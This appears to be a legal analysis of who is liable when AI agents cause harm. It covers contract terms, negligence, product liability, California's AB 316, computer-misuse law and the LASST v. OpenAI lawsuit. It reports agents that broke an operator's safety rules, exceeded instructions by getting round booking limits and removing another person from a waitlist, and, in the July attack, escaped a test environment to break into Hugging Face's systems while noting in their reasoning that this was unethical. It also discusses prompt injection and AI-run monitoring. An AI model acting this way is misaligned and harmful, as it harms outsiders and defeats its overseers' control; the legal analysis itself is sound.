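PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them while staying within the access that the token allowed. Brinsa distinguishes what an agent is told it may do from what its access lets it do, and argues that access usually determines how much damage is possible. The standard terms also assign responsibility by access, making the customer answer for what happens under its credentials. Brinsa reports a similar instinct in Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, who objected in September 2026 to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", but adds that no rule or court decision backs Ferguson's remarks.

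### When courts and statutes refuse such clauses

Courts generally enforce a liability cap between two businesses, even if one wrote it and the other only clicked to accept. The main exceptions are for very serious fault and unfair terms, and they vary with the contract's governing law.

California law governs Modal's agreement. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code voids contract terms that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violations of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the section also voids terms that limit damages for wilful injury, but that businesses may still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. Modal's cap would therefore probably hold if a careless mistake caused isolation to fail, but probably not if its staff harmed a customer on purpose.

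New York law, which governs Cognition's terms, also removes protection for gross negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a company that monitored fire alarms had failed to pass on signals from a burning Manhattan skyscraper. New York's highest court held that the company could not rely on its contract's limits on liability if it had been grossly negligent, meaning it had shown reckless indifference to the rights of others. A supplier might be grossly negligent if it kept its agent running for a week after learning that the agent was destroying customers' databases, but not if it had merely missed a flaw nobody had yet discovered.

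E2B, Daytona and Runtime chose Delaware law, which gives businesses wide freedom to allocate risk. But in *ABRY Partners v. F&W Acquisition* (2006), the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to let a seller cap its liability for deliberate lies in a contract. Delaware courts also want clear wording before they make one party indemnify another for the other's own negligence. Daytona's indemnity covers any claim arising from the customer's use and does not mention Daytona's negligence, so an operator could argue that it does not cover that negligence. E2B's indemnity excludes claims only to the extent that they result "exclusively" from E2B's negligence, so E2B has a better argument that the operator must pay even when both were negligent.

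Several European countries control standard terms more closely. Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that limits its liability for negligence in standard terms must show that the limit is reasonable. German courts do not let a business use standard terms to escape liability for gross negligence, even towards another business. These rules may not apply to a dispute between companies if their contract chooses American law. Consumers have firmer protection because the EU's Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 frees them from unfair terms they did not negotiate. ConductAtlas notes that broad consumer indemnities like OpenAI's may be hard to enforce in the EU and the UK for this reason.

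Article 13 of the EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, gives businesses some protection from terms that another business unilaterally imposes on them about data access, data use, or liability for breaking data-related obligations. A business is not bound by such a term if the term excludes or limits the other side's liability for intentional acts or gross negligence. The Act also presumes a term unfair if it inappropriately limits liability for a breach or inappropriately extends the liability of the business that had to accept it.

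An operator would face three obstacles in using Article 13 against a host's cap:

- It must have tried to negotiate. The Act's recitals exclude terms that one business supplied and the other simply accepted, which describes most accounts opened online.
- The claim must concern data. A host that lost an operator's database might be unable to rely on its cap, but the operator's payment to a hotel chain for lost bookings has little to do with data obligations.
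- The contract must be recent enough. The article applies to contracts concluded after 12 September 2025. It reaches older ones only from September 2027, and then only if they are open-ended or have a very long term.

According to AWS's *Recent changes*, the company added references to legal limits to its indemnity and liability clauses on 9 September 2025, three days before the Data Act began to apply. The current AWS agreement does not limit liability where the law forbids doing so. AWS presented the change as part of making its services simpler to use, and the wording applies to every country's law.

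An operator who defeats a cap must still prove that the host or vendor broke a promise or a legal duty, and that this caused the loss. In the hotel example the host's isolation worked as described, so an operator suing on the contract would probably recover nothing even if the host had no cap.

### Why the hotel chain can ignore these terms

E2B's terms exclude indirect losses to "you or any third party", but the hotel chain never accepted them, so the exclusion cannot reduce its claim. The caps, disclaimers and arbitration clauses don't bind the chain either. An outsider's position differs only if it has its own agreement with one of the companies, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI.

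The hotel chain can't benefit from the contracts either. E2B bans harmful uses of its service, but it doesn't let third parties enforce its terms, and Cognition has a similar clause. The hotel chain therefore could not sue the operator for breaking E2B's rules and would have to show that the operator broke a duty owed to the chain itself.

An indemnity doesn't change the outsider's rights. If a court ordered the host to pay the hotel chain, the host would have to pay even if the operator had promised to cover the claim and then gone bankrupt. The host could recover no more from the operator than the operator's assets and insurance allowed. The EU's new product liability rules go further and forbid companies to contract out of their liability to injured people under those rules.

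## Must the requester, the operator or the model vendor pay an injured outsider under ordinary tort law?

The hotel chain's most natural claim is negligence against the operator, which decided how the agent would work and could have limited it. The travel agency only asked for prices, and the model vendor can argue that other parties' actions came between its own and the accident. However, the chain lost only bookings, and in England and most American states that alone may defeat a negligence claim against all three.

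A negligence claimant must prove two things about causation, according to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability. The harm must not have happened without the breach, and it must be close enough to the risk that made the conduct careless. The second requirement, called proximate cause, depends largely on whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm, which is hard to judge when a model chose the steps.

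### The requester

In a small Australian incident reported in August 2026, an AI agent exceeded its instructions. A man known as Andrew had built the agent with OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, and reportedly used Anthropic's Claude as the model. He asked it to book his gym classes. According to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's publication, it got round the studio's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead.

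Andrew then asked whether the agent could move him up a waitlist. The booking system had no safeguard against one user cancelling another's place, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). The agent removed the person at the top of the list and reported that Andrew had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to put the other customer back, it said it could not. The story rests on Andrew's own account, and many readers doubted it because he works for a company that sells AI products.

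If the account is accurate, Andrew's second request is harder to defend than his first. The first was to book a class, and few people would expect that to lead to an intrusion. The second was to move him up a waitlist, which happens only when someone ahead leaves or loses a place. By then he may also have known that the agent had ignored the studio's limits. He had set up the agent himself, so he was its operator as well as the requester and could have required it to ask before changing anyone else's booking. But the stranger lost only a place in a queue, which a court would hardly count as damage.

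ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, linked the incident to a risk already described in its guidance, that agents may find loopholes that meet the wording of an instruction but not its intent. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to approve actions that could affect other people. The advice does not create a legal duty, but it makes it harder for later requesters to argue that nobody could have expected such an incident.

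The travel agency asked for public prices, and it had no reason to expect a two-day flood of requests. Its position would be worse if it had demanded updates every second, or if the chain had complained on the first day and the agency had let the job continue.

The hotel chain would not need to prove that the agency was careless if the law treated the agent as the agency's employee. Employers must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, a rule called vicarious liability. But Mallesons' *Agentic AI*, a law firm's guide to Australian law, explains that AI agents are IT systems, not employees or agents in the legal sense. The comparison with employees could also help the agency, because an employer is generally not liable for what an employee does "on a frolic of their own." Mallesons concludes that organisations should assume they will be liable for what their agents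 do.

*Acting with AI* applies both the frolic comparison and strict product liability to what it calls autonomous drift, where the agent departs from what the user wanted. It applies ordinary rules on defects and warnings when the agent is purely a tool, and rules drawn from independent contracting and professional malpractice when user and agent plan together. The hotel example does not fit neatly into any of these categories. A script that collects prices too fast is still doing its assigned task, just as an employee who drives carelessly to a delivery is still doing the employer's work. The comparison with a frolic would be stronger if the script had broken into the chain's systems to read unpublished rates.

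The agency most resembles a customer who hires an independent contractor, because it bought a service from a company that controlled how to do the work. In common-law countries, such customers are not usually liable for the contractor's negligence unless they chose the contractor carelessly or the work was inherently dangerous. Reading prices from a website is not dangerous, so an agency that gave an ordinary job to a reputable operator and had no warning of trouble would probably owe the hotel chain nothing.

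### The operator

The operator decided how fast scripts could send requests, which sites they could reach, whether anyone would read the code and how long a job could run unattended. People made these choices before the accident, so a court can judge them without asking whether software can be careless. Mallesons expects Australian courts to look at an organisation's safeguards and human oversight, and says that replacing a person with an agent without proper testing may itself be negligent.

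American lawyers often explain breach with Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

Suppose the operator could have limited its scripts' request rate by spending $2,000 on engineers' time. If there was a 2 percent chance that a script would otherwise cause a $500,000 loss, the expected loss was $10,000 and the operator should have added the limit. If the chance was 0.1 percent, the expected loss was $500 and the operator could reasonably have left it out. Courts seldom do this calculation, but the parties would argue about the same quantities. The probability would be the hardest to establish, and the operator's logs might be the best evidence of it.

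OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care in the July attack on Hugging Face. It had removed safeguards, given its models hacking tasks, and received several warnings that agents were reaching the internet without permission. Its strongest argument might be that nobody had foreseen an attack on that company, but Hugging Face would reply that OpenAI should have foreseen an attack on someone.

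Modal's customer, which left its application open to strangers, had none of these warnings. Courts are generally reluctant to make people pay for what strangers do with their property. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court held that a driver who left the key in a parked car owed no duty to a motorcyclist injured by the car's thief. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), it held that the owners of an unlocked bulldozer did owe a duty when joyriders started it, couldn't stop it and damaged nearby property. Hugging Face would compare the open sandbox to the bulldozer. The customer would answer that the sandbox was an ordinary computer, and that other people's agents had decided to misuse it.

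An operator may also argue that its software is a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this. According to the law firm Baker Botts, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity." British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

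The decision is a useful example but a weak precedent, because it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind courts, and the chatbot gave information but took no actions. Moffatt also had a claim for negligent misrepresentation because he was a customer who relied on what the airline told him, whereas the hotel chain did not rely on anything the operator said. The chain can cite *Moffatt* against an operator that blames its agent, but it still has to show that the operator owed it a duty.

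### The model vendor's duty to strangers

A manufacturer's duty of care extends beyond its own customers. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a wheel that Buick had bought from another company collapsed on a new car and injured the driver, who had bought the car from a dealer. New York's highest court held Buick liable because Buick could have found the defect by inspecting the wheel and could foresee that people other than the dealer would use the car. Later courts extended protection to bystanders. A model vendor that knows its customers will let the model run code on the internet can foresee harm to people it has never dealt with.

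Whether a vendor can foresee an accident depends on how generally a court describes it. A vendor could easily foresee that some script written by its model would send a website too many requests, but could hardly foresee that one would disable a particular hotel chain's booking server for two days. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects developers to argue that a harm was unforeseeable because the path to it was new or obscure, and considers this an unfair way to allocate responsibility. Abungu, who writes about personal injury, wants courts to recognise a duty by category and look closely at the facts only when they decide breach and proximate cause. That would make it harder for a vendor to get a case dismissed early, but the vendor could still show that it had tested carefully.

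Proof is another difficulty. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) reports AI companies' claim that they can't know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. Lior has more recently argued that a court may not need to know. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the circumstances alone may be enough to infer fault. That inference would work better against the operator in the hotel example than against the model vendor, because a two-day flood suggests that nobody was watching the job, and the vendor was not responsible for watching it.

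The vendor will also point to what others did after it supplied the model. The operator gave the script open outbound access, and in some cases a criminal will have planted instructions for the agent to find. Such an intervening act can break the causal chain, but American courts generally hold that it does not when the act is the risk the defendant should have guarded against. OpenAI tells developers to expect prompt injection, so neither OpenAI nor an operator that ignored this advice could easily call such an attack unforeseeable.

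### When a model counts as a product

Strict product liability does not require claimants to prove carelessness, so some have tried to apply it to AI. The leading American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the federal district court in Orlando, Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on the Character A.I. app. She sued the app's maker and Google, where the app's founders had worked on language models.

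The companies argued that the app was not a product and that its output was protected speech. In May 2025 the court let most of the case go ahead. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it, as the law firm Winston & Strawn explains. It was also "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech. The companies settled the case and four related suits in January 2026, according to AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

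Other courts have not settled the matter. In a 2023 ruling on the social media addiction cases, a federal court in California declined to classify whole platforms and instead asked whether particular features were products. Earlier that year, a California state court had found that Facebook was more like a service. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), twelve suits alleging psychological harm from ChatGPT are proceeding together in San Francisco, where OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software-based service." A separate suit on behalf of a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is closer to an outsider's claim, because it concerns harm to someone other than the chatbot's user.

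Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, conclude from *Garcia* and the social media cases that claimants do better when they challenge a design choice than when they argue about software in general. The hotel chain would therefore complain that the agent had no request limit and no automatic stop. It could also answer the free-speech defence more easily than Garcia could, because a script that floods a server does its damage by operating a machine, without anyone having to read or believe it.

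In the hotel example, the finished product would be the operator's agent, and the model would be one of its components. In *Garcia*, the court applied Florida's test for component suppliers to Google. Under that test, a supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

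The court held that Google would not be a supplier merely because Character A.I. used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property, AI technology and computing power without which the app could not exist, and the court held that these allegations, if true, were enough to make Google a supplier. It contrasted them with an earlier case in which a car seat maker had worked with Saturn on the design but had not taken a substantial part in fitting the seats into Saturn's cars.

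A vendor that sells every developer the same access to a model resembles the seat maker. It could still be liable if the model was defective, for example if it routinely wrote scripts that ignored a website's limits. It would be more exposed if it helped to design the operator's agent or ran the harness, as Anthropic does in its Managed Agents service. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that the component rules assume a manufacturer selected the parts in advance, and nobody does this when agents choose other companies' agents while they work.

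*Garcia* also covers aiding and abetting, a form of secondary liability. The claimant must show an underlying wrong, actual knowledge of it and substantial assistance. Carelessly failing to know is not enough, and neither is providing a routine service that anyone can buy. Garcia's claim survived because she alleged that Google's own research had revealed the dangers and that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies. A vendor that sold standard access to the operator in the hotel example, and never heard about the script, would lack that knowledge and would not have given substantial assistance.

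Even if a court treats the software as a product, strict liability may help the claimant less than its name suggests. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, notes that the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many judges follow, assesses design defects by weighing risks against benefits. That test is close to negligence. The claimant ordinarily has to show that a safer design was feasible, which is difficult if even the developers can't trace an output to a particular design choice.

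### Why lost bookings may not count

The common law is much more willing to compensate people for injury or property damage than for financial loss alone. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller. The US Supreme Court held that the company that had hired the ship could not recover for losing the use of it for two weeks, because the propeller belonged to someone else. Courts worry that one careless act could otherwise create unlimited claims. For example, a contractor whose carelessness closed a street could face claims from every shop that lost customers and from the shops' suppliers.

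The English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973) shows which losses an injured outsider can recover. Contractors cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory owner recovered for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but not for four more batches it could have processed while the power was off.

The hotel chain's $500,000 loss looks like the loss from the four missing batches. The chain lost customers while the server was slow for two days, but the server then worked again. If the overload from the same script had destroyed equipment, the chain could have claimed for the equipment and for the bookings it lost as a result.

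| What the script does | Loss | Likely result in negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Slows the booking server for two days | Lost bookings | Claim probably fails in most American states and in England |
| Burns out the chain's storage hardware | Replacement, and bookings lost because of the damage | The financial-loss rule is unlikely to bar the claim |
| Corrupts the booking database | Restoring the data, and lost bookings | Uncertain, because courts disagree on whether data is property |
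| Cuts a travel website's commission on the chain's rooms | Lost commission | Claim almost certainly fails |
| Disables a hotel's fire alarms, so that a guest is hurt | Medical costs and lost earnings | The financial-loss rule does not apply |

The hotel chain's best reply is that the script overloaded the chain's own server, so it lost the use of its own property, while the company in *Robins* lost money because of damage to another company's ship. Whether a temporary slowdown counts as injury to property is debatable, and the defendants would say that nothing was broken.

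A few courts make exceptions for victims whom the defendant could have identified in advance. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a chemical leak from a rail yard forced an airline to leave its terminal at Newark airport for about 12 hours. The New Jersey Supreme Court let the airline claim its lost business because the railway could foresee harm to that kind of neighbour. Australia's High Court allowed a similar claim in *Caltex Oil v. The Dredge "Willemstad"* (1976), after a dredge broke a pipeline that Caltex used but did not own. The hotel chain fits this exception rather well, because the agency asked for its prices, the script contained its web address, and there was no large group of unknown claimants.

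California's courts are less generous. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes near Los Angeles. The state's supreme court refused to let the businesses recover in negligence for financial losses alone. California makes an exception when the defendant and the claimant have a special relationship, typically because the defendant was doing something meant to benefit the claimant. That exception probably doesn't apply here, because the agency wanted the chain's prices in order to compete with it.

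Calling the agent a product would not avoid the problem, because American product liability also covers injury to people and other property but generally not lost profits alone. Trespass to chattels might avoid it. This tort covers intentional interference with someone's movable property, and American courts have applied it to computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim over a former employee's mass emails because they had neither damaged its computers nor impaired their functioning. A two-day flood plainly impairs a server, but the chain would still have to show that the operator or the agency intended the interference. Both would answer that they had intended only ordinary visits to a public website.

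Hugging Face could describe its losses more concretely. Agents ran commands on its servers, copied its code and altered datasets on its platform, and it had to repair its systems. It could argue that the agents' actions interfered with its property and caused the repair costs. OpenAI could more easily dispute claims for staff time and any loss of customer confidence as purely financial.

### What California's AB 316 changes

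Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in California who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue in defense that the AI acted on its own. Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the state's civil code as section 1714.46. Its definition of AI covers machine-based systems that vary in autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs.

The section still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The legislature's analysis gives the example of a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars without testing it on road closures. A car using the software accelerates at an unmarked closure and hits a pedestrian. The company cannot blame the software's "decision" to accelerate, but the pedestrian still has to show that the design or testing was deficient.

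TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability and removed arguments about foreseeability and user error. The Senate amended the bill to expressly preserve other defences, which resolves much of that objection, and Baker Botts agrees that the law does not create strict liability. Forbidden and permitted defences will still be hard to tell apart, because a competent lawyer will recast "the agent did it", which is forbidden, as "we took every sensible precaution and could not have foreseen this", which is allowed.

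The law may therefore matter less in court than its supporters hoped. The legislature's analysis called it "largely preemptive" and noted that no defendant had yet tested the autonomy defence. OpenAI has written that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions. If a company sues it in California over the July attack, section 1714.46 would prevent it from offering that as a defence, though it could still argue about foreseeability.

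Baker Botts reads the section as covering the whole supply chain, including the model's developer, any company that customises the model, the integrator and the business that deploys the result. That would include both the vendor and the operator in the hotel example. The travel agency has probably "used" the AI too, though it can still show that it was not careless. Srinivasan points out that the section gives little guidance when several companies' agents cause harm together. Each company can still blame the others' agents, because evidence of other people's fault remains admissible.

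The section does not define "used," so it is unclear whether it covers a sandbox host. A host that only supplies the computer has neither developed nor modified the model. The script it runs may be an ordinary program that infers nothing, so the host could argue that it ran the AI's output but never used AI. A claimant would reply that the agent could not have acted without the host's machines, and that the host earned money from every second of their use. The host's reading seems more natural, since we don't usually say that people who rent out tools use them. The claimant's argument would be stronger against a company that also supplies the harness, as AWS can with AgentCore.

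The answer makes little practical difference to most hosts. Losing the autonomy defence would not in itself make a host liable, and the section does not affect a host's main defence, which is that it had no duty to supervise its customers' code.

### Is reasonable care the right test?

Lawyers disagree about whether negligence is enough for agents. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts applying current law are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would have to show careless testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Carelessness is harder to prove while the industry is still working out good practice, but Calo thinks negligence can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. Ramakrishnan, who examines the development and release of large general-purpose models,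 also defends negligence, with qualifications.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. A court could divide responsibility this way by allocating fault, without imposing strict liability. The standard contracts instead push most of the loss onto the operator.

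Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, argues in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties, companies must ask whether negligence is an adequate framework. Suppose the operator in the hotel example had limited request rates, tested its agent and watched its jobs, but the model had still found an unexpected way to overload the server. Lior's inference from the circumstances would not help the hotel chain, because the operator could rebut it with its records. The chain would bear the loss although it had never chosen to deal with an agent. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, separates people who voluntarily rely on an agent from those it harms from outside, and the case for strict liability is strongest for the second group.

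Under American law, someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, must pay for the resulting physical harm however careful they were. The activity must carry a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and not be in common use. Hawthorne's concern matches the first condition. The second is a serious obstacle to claims over everyday agents, which many businesses now use, and it supports Calo's prediction. A test in which a laboratory removes a model's safeguards and sets it to attack software is much less common, so Hugging Face would have a better argument than the hotel chain.

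Even then, the rule covers physical harm, and neither company suffered any in the ordinary sense. A legislature could adopt strict liability for agents, but that would help the hotel chain only if the rule also covered lost profits.

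## Do computer-misuse laws apply when no person chose the intrusion?

Computer-misuse laws in the United States and Britain usually do not apply, because they require knowledge or intent, and an operator whose agent unexpectedly breaks into a system ordinarily has neither. The laws still matter to outsiders because American federal law lets victims recover revenue lost when service is interrupted, the kind of loss that may defeat the hotel chain's negligence claim. Lawsuits over the July attack on Hugging Face now test how much a company must know about its agents before it is legally responsible for their intrusion.

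### What hacking statutes require

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. California also has section 502 of its Penal Code, and the United Kingdom has the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

| Offence | Conduct | Mental state |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, access | Accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intends the access |
| CFAA, transmission | Sending a program, code or command that damages a computer | Knows of the sending and intends the damage |
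| CFAA, access causing damage | Accessing a computer without authorisation and damaging it | Intends the access; the damage may be reckless or accidental |
| California, section 502 | Among other things, accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to, or disrupting its services | Acts knowingly |
| UK, section 1 | Making a computer do something in order to get at programs or data | Intends to get access and knows that it is unauthorised |
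| UK, section 3 | Committing an unauthorised act that could impair a computer | Knows that the act is unauthorised, and intends the impairment or is reckless about it |

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he expected and disabled machines across the country. Morris argued that he had never intended the damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access. Losing control of a program is therefore no defence for someone who meant it to break in. An agent accident is different because it may involve an intrusion that no person chose.

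The transmission offence fits the hotel example better, since it does not require unauthorised access. The CFAA defines damage to include any impairment of a system's availability, so a two-day slowdown would qualify. The chain would still have to prove that someone intended the damage. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a union sent a housebuilder thousands of calls and emails that clogged its systems. A federal appeals court let the transmission claim proceed because the union intended to clog them, whereas the operator in the hotel example only wanted prices.

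If the chain could prove intent, it could recover its $500,000. The CFAA lets a victim sue for compensation, usually after showing at least $5,000 of loss within a year, and loss includes the cost of responding to an intrusion and revenue lost to interrupted service. Hugging Face's investigation and repairs would count too. But in 2001 Congress barred CFAA claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. That would be a model vendor's first defense. OpenAI could also try it against Hugging Face, which would reply that its complaint concerned how OpenAI ran its agents, not how it designed them. The 2001 limit doesn't affect ordinary negligence claims.

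Section 502 is broader. It covers anyone who knowingly "causes" access without permission or knowingly helps provide a means of unlawful access. Under the Penal Code, a person acts knowingly if they know the relevant facts, even if they don't know the act is illegal. The owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can sue for damages.

The British offences would rarely apply to an accident, because each requires the defendant to know that the access or act is unauthorised. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent a former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive email does not cover messages sent to disrupt its system. The hotel chain could make the same argument about visits to its website, but it would still need to show that the operator knew the visits went beyond that consent. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against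 information systems likewise requires member states to criminalise intentional attacks. It also makes a company liable when poor supervision lets someone under its authority commit such an offence for its benefit, but a person must still have committed the offence.

### Can a user authorise an agent to enter a site that forbids it?

An agent often enters a website with its user's password, so the user has agreed to the visit even if the site's owner has not. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns this kind of dispute. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out, then sued in federal court in San Francisco in November 2025 under the CFAA and section 502. It alleged that Comet disguised its agent's visits as those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity answered that the agent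 did only what the customer could have done in person.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, holding that it would probably win on both statutes. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the injunction later that month after Perplexity appealed.

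The judge had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). A company had logged in to Facebook with users' consent and carried on after Facebook sent a letter ordering it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' consent was not enough after the letter arrived. The same court treated public pages differently in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), where it thought that copying profiles anyone could see was probably not access without authorisation, even though LinkedIn had objected.

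The travel agency's agent read prices on a public website, so an access claim against the operator would be weak under *hiQ*. If the agent had used the agency's login to collect members' rates after the chain had sent the operator a letter telling it to stay out, *Power Ventures* would support the chain's claim. The letter would also be good evidence of what the operator knew.

*Amazon* is less helpful for the July attack because nobody at OpenAI is known to have decided that agents should enter Hugging Face. Perplexity's staff, by contrast, built Comet to enter Amazon accounts and kept it doing so after Amazon objected, so the dispute in that case is about whose permission counts.

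### Whose knowledge could be enough?

The table applies these rules to the hotel example and to the July attack. The last column gives the kind of evidence that could show an apparent accident was a knowing act.

| Party | What it probably knew | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Requester (the travel agency) | That an agent would read public prices | It asked the agent to get past a login or a block |
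| Operator | That scripts would visit the chain's website | Its staff learned that the server was failing and left the job running |
| Model vendor | That customers' agents write scripts of this kind | Its staff learned of a particular intrusion and kept supplying the model for it |
| Sandbox host | That a sandbox was contacting a booking server | It received a specific report of an intrusion and chose to assist it |
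| Modal's customer in July | That strangers could run code in its application | It saw the agents' traffic and left the application open for them |
| OpenAI in July | That its agents had escaped their test environment before | Its staff knew that agents were entering other companies' systems |

Even with the evidence in the last column, a claimant would have to show that the party accessed the computer, caused the access or did something else the statute covers. A host that ignores a complaint has not clearly done any of these. The case against Modal's customer is similar, but harder to make because the agents took over the customer's own container.

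Courts generally treat what employees learn at work as the company's knowledge. Ignoring a warning can also count as knowledge under the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must both believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning of it. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking a substantial risk, is not enough, and neither is negligence.

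An operator would meet both conditions if its engineer read the hotel chain's complaint and switched off the logs to avoid seeing more, but would probably meet neither if the engineer never opened the complaint. This gives companies an awkward incentive not to look closely at their agents, because staff who do so acquire knowledge that inattentive staff do not.

Automated monitoring can make it harder to show that a company knew about an intrusion. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, which helped investigate the July attack, has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. If a monitoring model flags an intrusion and no employee reads the alert, the company will argue that nobody knew. Courts have no settled rule that treats a program's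 output as its owner's knowledge, but a company that arranged for alerts to go unread would risk a finding of wilful blindness.

### *LASST v. OpenAI*

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit that owned none of the computers involved, filed the first lawsuit over the attack, suing OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff but was not taking action for "structural reasons".

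LASST could not sue for damages under section 502 because the agents had not broken into its computers. It relied instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over any unlawful or unfair business practice and treats a breach of another statute as unlawful. LASST alleges that OpenAI breached section 502 by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing others to do so, by taking data, and by introducing a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for code such as a virus.

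To have standing under the Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must have lost money or property. LASST claims that its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident, and that they had given three briefings. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) is good authority for standing on that basis. The California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer after the association's staff had spent more than 200 hours responding to the insurer's policy, not counting time spent preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI could respond that explaining AI incidents to officials is LASST's normal work, so the attack cost it nothing extra.

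The complaint alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). As evidence of knowledge, LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable its safeguards against hacking and to set agents tasks that they could not solve as intended, the warnings before the attack, and OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July.

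These facts prove that OpenAI's staff knew the agents could escape, but they are weaker evidence that staff knew the agents were breaking into other companies' computers. The complaint lists a May attack on RubyGems, a library of software packages, but *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) includes it among the incidents that became known only after July. LASST would need internal records to show that someone at OpenAI understood earlier what the agents were doing. The restart on 7 July is LASST's best evidence of wilful blindness, if staff chose not to find out where the agents had been. OpenAI can answer that it rebuilt the compromised package service before restarting, which suggests that the repair was inadequate, not that staff wanted to stay ignorant.

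LASST also quotes the agents' reasoning. Some wrote that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical," and one called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking." If an employee had written this, the law would treat the employee's knowledge as the company's. But an agent is not an employee, and a court would have to extend that rule to software before these passages could prove OpenAI's state of mind.

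LASST cites California's AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST must still prove knowledge, which OpenAI can deny without blaming anyone. The law also refers to AI alleged to have caused "a harm to the plaintiff", so OpenAI could argue that the agents harmed Hugging Face and that LASST's staff chose to spend time on the matter.

LASST seeks court orders and its lawyers' fees, but no damages. One order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. Because that order covers only knowing access, OpenAI could defend a later breach by arguing that it had not known. The other order would forbid unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. Whitmer told Axios that the aim is to make OpenAI and the rest of the industry change how they develop models.

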